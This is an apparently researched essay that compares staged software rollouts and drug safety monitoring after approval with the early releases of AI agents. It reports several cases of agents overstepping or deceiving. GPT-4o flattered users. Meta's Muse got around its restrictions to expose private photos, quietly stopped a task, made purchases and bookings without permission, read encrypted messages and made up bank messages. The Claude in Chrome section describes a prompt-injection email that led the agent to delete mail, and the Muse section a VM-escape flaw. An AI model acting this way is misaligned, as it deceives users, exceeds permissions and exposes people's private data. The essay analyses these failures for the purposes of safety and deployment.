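In another Azure case, an update to network software left some machines with old firmware and a new driver because the upgrade script had missed one hardware revision. The machines began crashing between 24 and 72 hours after the update, so a canary that lasted an hour would have missed the problem. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update, although other updates were under way on the same machines, and stopped it at the canary stage.

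### Changes that skip the stages

A company can stage its releases carefully and still cause a worldwide outage with a change it doesn't consider a release. On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside Windows, crashed 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

CrowdStrike (2024) said after the outage that it released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a configuration file that helped the sensor recognise suspicious behaviour, and such files went to customers' machines without those stages. Customers who had stayed two versions behind received it too.

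CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a template for these files that defined 21 input fields, when the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm until a new file depended on the last field. A program that should have rejected that file had a bug. The trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels reports that CrowdStrike also relied on its tests of the template and on the success of earlier files. That success was weak evidence, because none of the earlier files had needed the missing input.

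CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. The company has since started releasing these files in stages too.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. Willison (2025) quotes its chief executive, Matthew Prince, on the cause. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then produced duplicate entries in a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size and went to every machine in the network, where it exceeded the size limit of the software that read it and crashed that software. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) reports that the failures lasted several hours and disrupted thousands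 of sites and services, including X.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually. According to Prince's report, the system generated a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad if it came from a part of the database that engineers had already changed. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led staff to suspect an attack. The gradual change made the fault harder to diagnose and didn't limit the damage, because each new file went to the whole network at once.

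Changes to an AI agent can bypass a canary release in many ways. A developer can change the agent's instructions, list of tools or safety filter without releasing a new version of the software, and each change can alter what the agent does for every user.

### Code that nobody runs during the rollout

A staged rollout missed the fault behind Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025. According to the company's incident report, Google added new quota checks on May 29 to Service Control, the system that decides whether to allow requests to its cloud services, and rolled them out region by region without trouble. But the faulty code ran only in response to a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

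Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the system, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in region after region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within about 40, but one large region took almost three hours to recover because so many restarting servers overloaded the database they depended on.

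More traffic during the rollout wouldn't have helped, because no ordinary request could trigger the fault. The two weeks without errors were evidence only about the code that ran. In this situation the company has to supply input that makes the new code run, or turn the code on in stages as well as installing it in stages. According to Google's report, a feature flag, which is a switch that turns code on for chosen users or regions, would have exposed the problem before it reached customers.

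Agents may well have more unused code than this when they launch, since a tool that cancels subscriptions or restores old backups might go unused throughout a beta. Developers can at least look for such gaps by counting how often early users called each tool.

### Harm that the metrics don't measure

Sometimes a fault occurs repeatedly in the early cohort without affecting the figures used to decide on the release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

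*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, says that automated tests looked good before the launch and that the small number of users who compared the new version with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, watched the reactions over the weekend and began a full rollback on Monday.

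Testing with more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people can like flattery that harms them, and approval might rise along with the harm. The useful warning came from a few testers who had no numbers to support it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when the user comparison looks good. This gives testers more influence, but the company still has to judge which vague concerns justify stopping a release.

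Anthropic barely detected the harm at all. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs made answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of those requests. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

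Anthropic was already using benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups. Its tests didn't capture the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users chose to report them. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent.

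Detecting the early stage of the routing bug would have taken a lot of data, even with a good measure of answer quality. If 1% of Claude's answers were normally bad, and the bug spoiled a tenth of the 0.8% of answers it affected, the overall rate of bad answers would rise to about 1.08%. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting that rise would take about 250,000 answers in each group, all judged correctly. Individual users could have a much worse experience than this average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A developer who compares whole conversations, or looks for users whose results suddenly get worse, may therefore find such a bug sooner than one who compares average scores.

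## What does drug safety after approval show about waiting?

Medicine has a much longer record than software of products that passed testing but proved dangerous after they went on sale. Researchers have followed hundreds of drugs for decades after approval and recorded when any received a serious new warning or left the market. A US advocacy group has used this evidence to tell patients how many years to wait before taking a new drug, a very explicit example of deliberate late adoption.

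### Why trials miss rare harms

Most of the main clinical trials supporting a drug's approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. By the rule of three, if a trial of 1,000 patients finds no liver failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases if a million people take the drug. A six-month trial also can't reveal a harm that takes two years to develop.

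Trial patients also differ from the people who take the drug later. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, notes that trial patients tend to be relatively alike, and that some trials start with a run-in period before assigning patients to groups. Patients who tolerate the drug badly may drop out during this period, so the results leave them out.

Once a drug is on sale, doctors can prescribe it to people unlike anyone in the trials. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of cisapride, which the FDA approved for adults with acid reflux at night. Many paediatricians gave it to infants with reflux, and 24 of those infants reportedly died. The drug later left the market because it could damage the heart when taken with certain other medicines. Such interactions account for 4 of the 16 withdrawals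 the paper recorded, and a trial can easily miss them if few of its patients take the other medicine.

Sometimes a trial reveals a drug's harm and the drug goes on sale anyway. The FDA approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin despite reports of disturbed heart rhythm and two deaths it may have caused. The drug left the market two years later because it harmed the heart. More testing wouldn't have helped, since the FDA already had the warning.

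### How surveillance works after approval

Post-marketing surveillance means collecting evidence of a drug's harms after it is approved for sale. Much of it starts when a doctor or patient reports a problem they suspect a drug caused. In the United States, these reports go to the FDA's MedWatch system. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in the mid-1960s, after doctors linked the morning sickness drug thalidomide to birth defects. Regulators look for patterns in the reports and can then order a study, change the label, restrict the drug's use or take it off the market.

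The boxed warning, also called a black box warning, is the strongest warning on a US drug label and covers risks of death or serious injury. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* explains that the FDA's rules call for a warning once plausible information links a drug to a significant risk, even if nobody has proved that the drug causes it.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found through intensive searching with those the system had received. In the median study, 94% were missing from the system. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

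Januskiene, Segec and colleagues (2020), in *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors*, surveyed 2,918 people across Europe about their reasons for not reporting drug reactions. The most common reason was that the reaction was already known (35%). Others were that it wasn't serious (18%) or that they weren't sure the drug had caused it. Leaving a reaction unreported does little harm if it really is well known. Doubt about the cause is more of a problem, because a doctor would be unsure about a new kind of reaction.

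Even so, a few reports can be enough to remove a drug. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that for 71% of the products, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients. That share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008.

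Regulators can also make a company study its drug after launch, but such studies often add little. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 compulsory studies, and most produced no significant new safety information. None had a comparison group, which makes it hard to tell a drug's side effects from the patients' other illnesses.

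### The seven-year rule

Lasser and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors should hesitate to prescribe new drugs. They took all 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999 and searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a standard collection of drug labels, for boxed warnings added after approval. They also listed every drug withdrawn from the market for safety reasons.

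By 2000, 56 of the 548 drugs (10.2%) had acquired a new boxed warning or left the market. This understates the risk, because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. Adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Some drugs had several of these changes, and half of the 81 changes came within seven years of approval. Withdrawals tended to come sooner, half of them within two years.

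Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy organisation, had advised patients since 1999 to wait five years before taking a new drug. Its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, raised the wait to at least seven years in *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs* (2002), except for the rare "breakthrough" drugs with a documented advantage over older ones. The organisation was not neutral about the study, because Sidney Wolfe, who directed its Health Research Group, co-wrote it, and two of his co-authors had worked there.

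The seven-year cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Wolfe defends it partly because 94% of the withdrawals had happened by then, in an article published by NPS MedicineWise, an Australian organisation that gave advice on medicines. But the dates that Lasser and colleagues list give 14 of 16, or 88%. A five-year wait would have covered 13 of the 16, so the two extra years mainly allow more time for boxed warnings to appear.

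If the 20% risk splits evenly at year seven, as the label changes and withdrawals did, a drug has roughly a 10% chance of serious regulatory action in its first seven years and another 10% in the following 18. That averages about 1.4 percentage points a year at first and 0.6 afterwards. In any given year, a patient who starts the drug in its eighth year is therefore less than half as likely to see a serious new warning or withdrawal as one who took it during the first seven, but half of the total risk is still to come.

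These figures show when regulators and manufacturers acted, but the drugs were harmful from the start. A drug is chemically no safer in year eight than in year one. Waiting helps because some of the worst drugs are off the market by then, and doctors know more about who shouldn't take the ones that remain. The stimulant pemoline had been on the market for almost 23 years before it received a boxed warning about liver damage, so patients who had waited seven years to take it still started without that warning.

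The speed of uptake also matters, because a new drug may reach millions of people in its first two years on sale. Almost 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs that left the US market between September 1997 and September 1998, and three of those five had been on sale for less than two years. An approved drug usually goes from a few thousand trial patients to anyone with a prescription, with no stage in between.

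### Later studies of the rule

With more years of data, boxed warnings appear to come later than the earlier work suggested. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) extended that work to all 748 new drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. Of these, 114 received at least one boxed warning and 32 were withdrawn for safety reasons. Public Citizen's *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014) reports that half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, and that withdrawals occurred as late as 30 years after release. It also reports that a new drug's estimated chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years had risen to one in three.

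The 12-year figure and the earlier seven-year figure aren't directly comparable, because the latter includes withdrawals, which tend to come sooner. Longer observation also gives late warnings time to appear. A study that ended in 2000 couldn't have included a warning issued 12 years after a drug's approval in 1998. On the newer figures, more than half of boxed warnings come after the seven-year wait. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, kept the rule anyway. He accepts that warnings and withdrawals will continue after seven years, but argues that older alternatives are still safer on average. This is a more modest claim than saying seven years is enough to reveal a drug's dangers.

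Other studies give shorter times, partly because they count milder events. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological medicines approved from 2001 to 2010, according to the medical news site Healio (2017). They estimated that 30.8% had a safety event within ten years, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and the public to a risk. A patient who waited about four years would have had the first public alert for half of the drugs that ever got one, though not necessarily the most serious alert.

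In Canada, Lexchin found that 22 of 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 had left the market by October 2013, after a median of about three and a half years. By the dates in the study, 16 of the 22 left within seven years. Half of the 22 had no serious safety warning first, so patients who relied on warnings instead of waiting would have had no notice. One that left later, a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin, had been on the market for 21 years when regulators acted on evidence linking it to cancer.

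#### The delay between a report and a decision

Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 products that had left the market in at least one country. For drugs launched after 1960, the harm that led to withdrawal was first reported a median of 4 years after launch, and the first withdrawal came a median of 10 years after launch. The median gap between report and withdrawal was 3 years, since medians of separate intervals don't have to add up. Earlier reports weren't associated with faster decisions, and 39% of the products left the market in only one country. Because the study included only products that were eventually withdrawn, its figures can't be used to estimate how likely a new drug is to be dangerous.

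The diet drug sibutramine is an extreme case of slow action. Wolfe writes in an article for NPS MedicineWise that there was clear evidence of a heart risk when the FDA approved the drug in 1997. Public Citizen petitioned for a ban in 2002, but the drug stayed on the US market until 2010. A patient who followed the seven-year rule could have started taking it in 2004, two years after the petition.

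Patients could in principle shorten their wait by reading the first case reports instead of waiting for a regulator. But a case report is weak evidence, and many presumably concern drugs that turn out to be safe. A patient who avoided every drug with a worrying case report might have few left to take.

#### Drugs for people who can't wait

Public Citizen's exception for breakthrough drugs is sensible because a patient with no good alternative has more to lose by waiting, but the exception doesn't make those drugs safer. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020 on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. Later, 36 of them (69%) had a safety action, and the first came after a median of 2.2 years.

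Most of these actions added warnings to the label's ordinary list. Six drugs received a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with standard approval, so it can't show that early approval caused the later problems. Of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had made safety analysis part of the studies needed to confirm benefit, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for such analysis when it was already worried about a drug, but closer study probably also finds more safety problems.

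The benefit that justifies an exception may also go unconfirmed. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covered 167 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. By August 2024, 31 of those uses had lost their approval, after a median of 3.8 years. A patient who took a drug early for one of those 31 uses accepted an unknown risk in return for a benefit that later studies may have failed to confirm.

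### What waiting costs

Delaying a useful drug leaves some patients untreated. Economists call the gap between a drug's availability elsewhere and its approval in a slower country the drug lag. Thalidomide is the best-known argument for being slow. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, but very few in the United States, where the FDA hadn't approved it. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, argues that the stricter US law that followed did more harm than thalidomide because it reduced the number of useful drugs that companies developed and sold.

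Beta blockers, which lower the risk for heart attack survivors, are a standard example of the harm that waiting can do. According to Econlib, an economics site, European patients could get them from 1967, but American patients had to wait until 1976. The FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours and ordered animal studies. Critics cited an estimate that beta blockers saved at least 10,000 lives a year. People who die because they couldn't get a drug are much harder to identify than people a drug has injured, so a cautious regulator gets less blame for those deaths.

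Estimates of the total deaths from delayed drug approval vary widely. *Quotations*, a collection on a website critical of the FDA, includes a 1985 estimate by Dale Gieringer that delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while strict regulation prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The first range is too wide to show much beyond the direction of the effect.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, examines a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. The paper estimates that earlier access to drugs brought benefits worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, against an extreme upper bound of 56,000 years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The benefit figure converts economic gains into equivalent years of life, so it isn't a count of people who survived. The loss figure leaves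 out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Even with those reservations, a gain at least three times the estimated loss is a serious argument against making everyone wait.

Researchers disagree about whether the faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, Frank and colleagues found 26.7 boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 before it. They couldn't establish that the law caused the difference. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) had earlier found no significant difference in boxed warnings, but it followed the newer drugs for less time and didn't count withdrawals.

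None of these estimates measures how much patients lose by following the seven-year rule. A slow regulator keeps a drug from everybody, including patients with no other treatment, but a patient who follows the rule skips a new drug only when an older one works about as well, and so may lose very little. The loss depends on correctly judging which drugs are breakthroughs when there is the least evidence about them.

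### Restricting and labelling new medicines

Regulators can restrict a drug without banning it. The FDA can limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive a drug, or require regular tests while a patient takes it. The acne drug isotretinoin, for example, can cause severe birth defects. Its boxed warning came to require that a woman who might become pregnant have severe acne that other treatments hadn't helped, understand the instructions, use two methods of contraception and take a pregnancy test before starting the drug.

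These conditions appeared on the label more than six years after approval, in response to a harm doctors already knew about, whereas the first stage of a staged rollout is a way to find unknown harms. They limit use according to the patient's circumstances rather than a fixed number of people, so they can stay in place as long as the danger lasts.

Britain's black triangle is closer to an early stage of a rollout, though it doesn't restrict anyone. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains in *The Black Triangle Scheme* (2009) that an upside-down black triangle beside a medicine's name is a request for doctors and patients to report every suspected reaction. For established medicines, the regulator mainly wants reports of serious or unexpected reactions. The symbol marks new active substances, new combinations and new ways of giving a drug.

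An old medicine can get the triangle back when its use changes. This happened to the blood-pressure drug losartan when regulators approved it for heart failure, and to the antifungal caspofungin when they approved it for children. In effect, the scheme treats a familiar product as partly untested when it has a new kind of user. In 2009 the regulator usually reviewed a medicine's triangle after two years. By 2024, according to MHRA's *FOI 23/1013*, the typical period was five years, with extensions possible.

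The evidence that the symbol increases reporting is weak. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared reports from the year before and the year after 11 substances joined the equivalent European list. Reporting didn't jump immediately for any of them. It rose gradually for two of the five new products, by 10% and 13% a month, and fell for three of the six older substances. The study needed a year of earlier reports for comparison, so it couldn't include medicines that had carried the triangle from launch, for which the symbol might matter most. In a related survey by the same team, one person in five misunderstood the symbol.

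### How far the comparison extends to agents

The drug record supports several of the worries about early releases of agents. Tests on a small, fairly uniform group miss rare harms, and people then use the product in ways nobody tested. An agent that works well alone may fail when a user connects it to another company's tool, much as cisapride became dangerous alongside certain medicines. Most people who notice a problem don't report it, and a report may take years to change anything. The black triangle's results also suggest that a "beta" label on an agent won't by itself produce many more reports.

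A few months of an agent's use could reveal problems that would take years to find with a drug, if someone checks the agent's logs. Some drug harms, such as cancer, take years to develop, and others go unnoticed because doctors attribute them to the patient's illness. An agent usually does its damage within minutes or days, and a popular one can carry out more tasks in a week than a drug has patients in a decade. The developer also often has a log of every action, whereas a drug company can't observe what its product does in each patient.

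Waiting provides more evidence when the product stays the same. A drug doesn't change after sale, so a patient who starts in year eight can rely on seven years of other patients' experience with the same product. Developers change agents often. If a company replaces the underlying model every two months, a customer who waits six months gets an agent whose current model has been in use for at most two months. The earlier record is still evidence about the company and the parts that haven't changed, but it provides much less evidence about the current agent than six months of use without changes would.

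Changes to an agent after release can also help later users. If a drug turns out to damage the liver, its manufacturer can't change the molecule and can only warn people or stop selling it. A developer can correct an agent for every user in an afternoon. People who wait to adopt an agent may therefore get a better product, whereas waiting to take a drug mostly gives them better information about the same one.

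Drug manufacturers also have a legal duty to report harms that they learn of. *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. Even so, because of the duty, regulators hear about many harms that companies would rather not publicise, and people outside the companies eventually learn of some of them. Reporting duties for AI incidents are newer and narrower, so someone waiting to adopt an agent has less reason to treat a lack of reported harms as a good sign.

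Finally, no adversary changes a drug's side effects to get around safety measures. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients this year will affect about the same share of similar patients next year. This stability lets researchers use the records of 548 drugs to estimate the risk of the next one, and it makes the drug record a reasonable guide to an agent's accidents. But the record offers almost no guidance about how long to wait when the risk is prompt injection, because attackers can develop a new method at any time.

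## What did the early releases of agent products reveal?

Agent products are too new and too few for a count like the one Lasser and colleagues made of 548 drugs. The evidence comes from individual histories pieced together from developers' announcements, press reports and customers' complaints. Anthropic gave its browser agent to 1,000 volunteers and took a year to make it generally available. Meta tested its agent, Muse, on its own employees and then offered it to the whole United States. OpenAI usually released its agents to its highest-paying subscribers first. The coding company Replit learned of a serious fault in its agent when the product was already on general sale.

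### Claude in Chrome: a year from pilot to general availability

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude model read pages, click links and fill in forms on sites where the user is logged in. Anthropic announced a pilot on August 26, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the first users would be 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan, who could apply through a waitlist.

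Anthropic already knew that its browser agent was seriously vulnerable to prompt injection. In tests using 123 cases across 29 scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded before Anthropic added new safeguards. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. The safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as invisible form fields, they cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely.

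Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without fully reliable protection. His objection also applies to the pilot, because the volunteers received an agent that had failed against about one attack in nine.

Anthropic took steps to protect the volunteers. The tests used an autonomous mode, but the default settings required users to approve high-risk actions such as purchases. The company blocked financial sites, looked for volunteers without safety-critical or sensitive setups, and advised them to keep the agent away from legal and medical information. These precautions made the pilot safer but less informative. Volunteers who followed the advice provided little evidence about how the agent handles medical records, and their supervision could hide failures.

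In November 2025, Anthropic opened the Claude in Chrome extension to all Max subscribers as a beta, with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and stronger safeguards. In August 2026, the company made it available on every paid plan (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). By then Claude could act in the browser without the user approving each step, while a classifier checked every action against the user's request. Users can require approval instead, but those who let Claude act without it have fewer chances to catch a mistake than the first volunteers had.

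### Why the attack figures don't form a trend

Anthropic published attack success rates at all three stages. The rates come from three different tests, so the drop from 23.6% to almost nothing may not reflect a steady decline.

| Test | Version of the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 test cases | Without new safeguards | 23.6% |
| | With new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker that adapts | Sonnet 4, original safeguards | 10.7% |
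| | Sonnet 4, improved safeguards | 2.0% |
| | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026: stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| | Opus 5, all safeguards | 0% |
| | Fable 5, all safeguards | 0.3% |

The November attacker was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. By August 2026, Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in an evaluation that dated from the pilot, even without added safeguards. The evaluation could no longer measure progress, so the company replaced it with a harder one.

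Anthropic ran both of the later tests on Opus 4.5. With the safeguards of November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded in the first test and 16.7% in the second, almost 12 times the rate, although the agent was nearly the same. Most of the difference probably comes from the stronger attacks, but Anthropic had also changed other parts of the testing. The model that graded the November results was no longer available, so the company used a more capable grading system and checked successful attacks by hand. It also ran Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which it had left off in November.

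The percentages in the two later tests also exclude attacks the agent never encountered, for instance because it didn't open the malicious page. A model that opens fewer unnecessary pages may therefore be safer in use than its score suggests.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In November 2025, the improved safeguards cut successful attacks on Sonnet 4 by about four-fifths, and in August 2026 the newest models with every safeguard did far better than Opus 4.5. The agent did become harder to attack. But the 1.4% from November 2025 was far too low as a forecast for the attacks that red-teamers had assembled nine months later. The 0% from August 2026 could also prove too low against later attacks.

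### What the pilot users contributed

Anthropic said it ran the pilot because its own testers couldn't reproduce the variety of sites people visit, the requests they make or the ways malicious content appears in practice. It hoped volunteers would reveal attack patterns missing from its tests.

A year later, Anthropic said the library of attacks it uses to train Claude draws on its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and "real-world monitoring." It didn't say how many attacks came from monitoring, or whether any involved the first 1,000 users. All the attack success rates it published come from testers.

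The public record doesn't show whether the pilot revealed any attack that red-teaming would have missed. That depends largely on how many attacks reached the volunteers. Anthropic would have learned nothing about attacks if none did, but if ten had reached users in autonomous mode, each with an 11.2% chance of success, it would have had a 70% chance of at least one successful attack to study.

The volunteers may have been more useful for measuring how often a safeguard flags harmless pages, since ordinary browsing is the best way to find that out. Anthropic also planned to design its permission controls around what it learned about how people wanted to work with the agent.

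The evidence that the pilot limited harm is stronger. For about three months, only 1,000 people could use the version with the weakest defences, and Anthropic built much better ones during that time. It could have built them without outside users, but then it would have had no evidence from real browsing.

### Muse before its launch

Muse, Meta's personal agent, can send email, book travel or negotiate the sale of a car for its user. Meta modelled it on the open-source agent OpenClaw. The Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports more than 10 million downloads between Muse's launch in September 2026 and mid-November.

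Meta's employees used Muse first and posted their complaints internally. The company put off a release in April to make the agent more secure. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Paul that the extra work had brought Muse up to "the minimum bar" for public release.

Employees were still reporting serious problems in the week of the launch. One had asked for help identifying the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its restrictions and exposed the person's private iCloud photos. Another had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, passed over other errors without notice and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason. (A third was delighted with Muse, which had handled the logistics of a three-week honeymoon.)

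A user who trusts the agent would discover the ticket fault only after the tickets had sold out, and might assume they were never available.

#### A late security repair

Meta's engineers found a more dangerous problem shortly before the launch. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres meant to keep the agent away from other users and from Meta's systems. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user escape the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases.

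The issue reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it. Repairs began on August 27, less than two weeks before the September 8 launch. An internal post described the effort as lasting a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after the launch.

A source at Meta told Koebler that managers wanted fixes that wouldn't delay the launch, and that the result was "half-baked protections". This is one anonymous person's judgement, and Meta said it was proud of its safety work. Koebler notes that a security push like this isn't unusual before a major launch. The engineers found the flaws before any outside user could exploit them, which is the purpose of testing before release.

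More months of ordinary use by employees probably wouldn't have revealed this problem, because someone planning a holiday has no reason to try to break out of a virtual machine. At least one of the flaws was related to a weakness in widely used software that had become public in July, so it came to light through security research.

#### Reports that did and didn't stop something

The photo and ticket problems occurred among the early users, who noticed and reported them, so the first two of the five links held. The third probably did too, since many employees posted in a feedback group for the team building Muse. The fourth is more doubtful. Meta had shown in April that it could hold back a release, but in September it launched on schedule, and it didn't respond to Paul's questions about the incidents in the posts. It may have fixed some of the problems by launch day.

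Meta tested a "human concierge", in which contractors made some of the phone calls that users requested from Muse, as Pearl (2026) describes in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*. Meta did roll back this internal experiment after employees raised privacy concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). One contractor had also made a racist remark during a call. An internal experiment is much easier to cancel than a product launch, because it has no advertising campaign and few people are waiting for it.

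### Muse in public use

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a rollout across the United States on phones and the web, with most uses free, and did not mention a limited public beta. Starting in one country is a form of staging, but a first stage open to the whole country can grow very quickly. According to CNA, Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts.

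Meta has disclosed that about a quarter of account holders return each day. With 10 million accounts, that would be 2.5 million daily users. If each gave Muse one task a day, a failure that happens once in a million tasks would occur about 17 times a week. At that scale, even very rare faults would show up within days, but members of the public would be the ones encountering them.

Reports of trouble began in the first weeks:

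- By September 25, an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and the personal information on it. The researcher told Meta through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security problems. Meta decided to add a clearer safety warning, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).
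- In late September, a user named Matt Robb wrote that Muse had agreed a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, given out his home address and arranged a pickup. The buyer came to his building and waited, and Robb learned of it only afterwards.
- On September 28, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) relayed an accusation that Muse had copied a user's private messages from a Mac even after instructions not to.

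Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, points out that Robb's screenshots don't establish whether Muse exceeded its permissions in the Marketplace incident or acted on an approval he had given earlier. TechSpot's claim that Muse acted without permission therefore goes further than the evidence. David Singleton of Meta said the company was investigating, and that in similar cases it had always found that Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly.

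Even if Meta is right about those cases, the approval request probably isn't clear enough if several users approve a sale without realising that a stranger will come to their home. A developer who counts only broken permissions as failures would miss this. The buyer, who had never agreed to test anything, also wasted a trip.

#### The November reports

On November 18, Paul published an account of more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse since its launch. Employees described messages about childcare they hadn't requested and products they hadn't ordered. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that one employee reported a non-refundable Airbnb booking made without permission.

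The posts about Signal, an encrypted messaging service, led to the clearest finding. Muse had reminded an employee to answer her sister's Signal message, although she couldn't remember giving it access to other apps. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages using permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

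In *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), a Meta spokesperson says that Android users have to opt in before any app can read their notifications. This is consistent with the employee's account, because people can agree to notification access during setup without realising that it includes the contents of encrypted messages. Because the behaviour followed from the permissions, a few testers could reproduce it once they had a description. A small beta could have revealed it just as well, if someone had noticed and complained.

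The bank messages are harder to interpret. One employee was discussing weather and tides for fishing when Muse mentioned the balances of two bank accounts. He had never connected a bank account and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. A member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts pushed the agent to start conversations between sessions, and that it appeared to respond by making up messages, often about money or safety.

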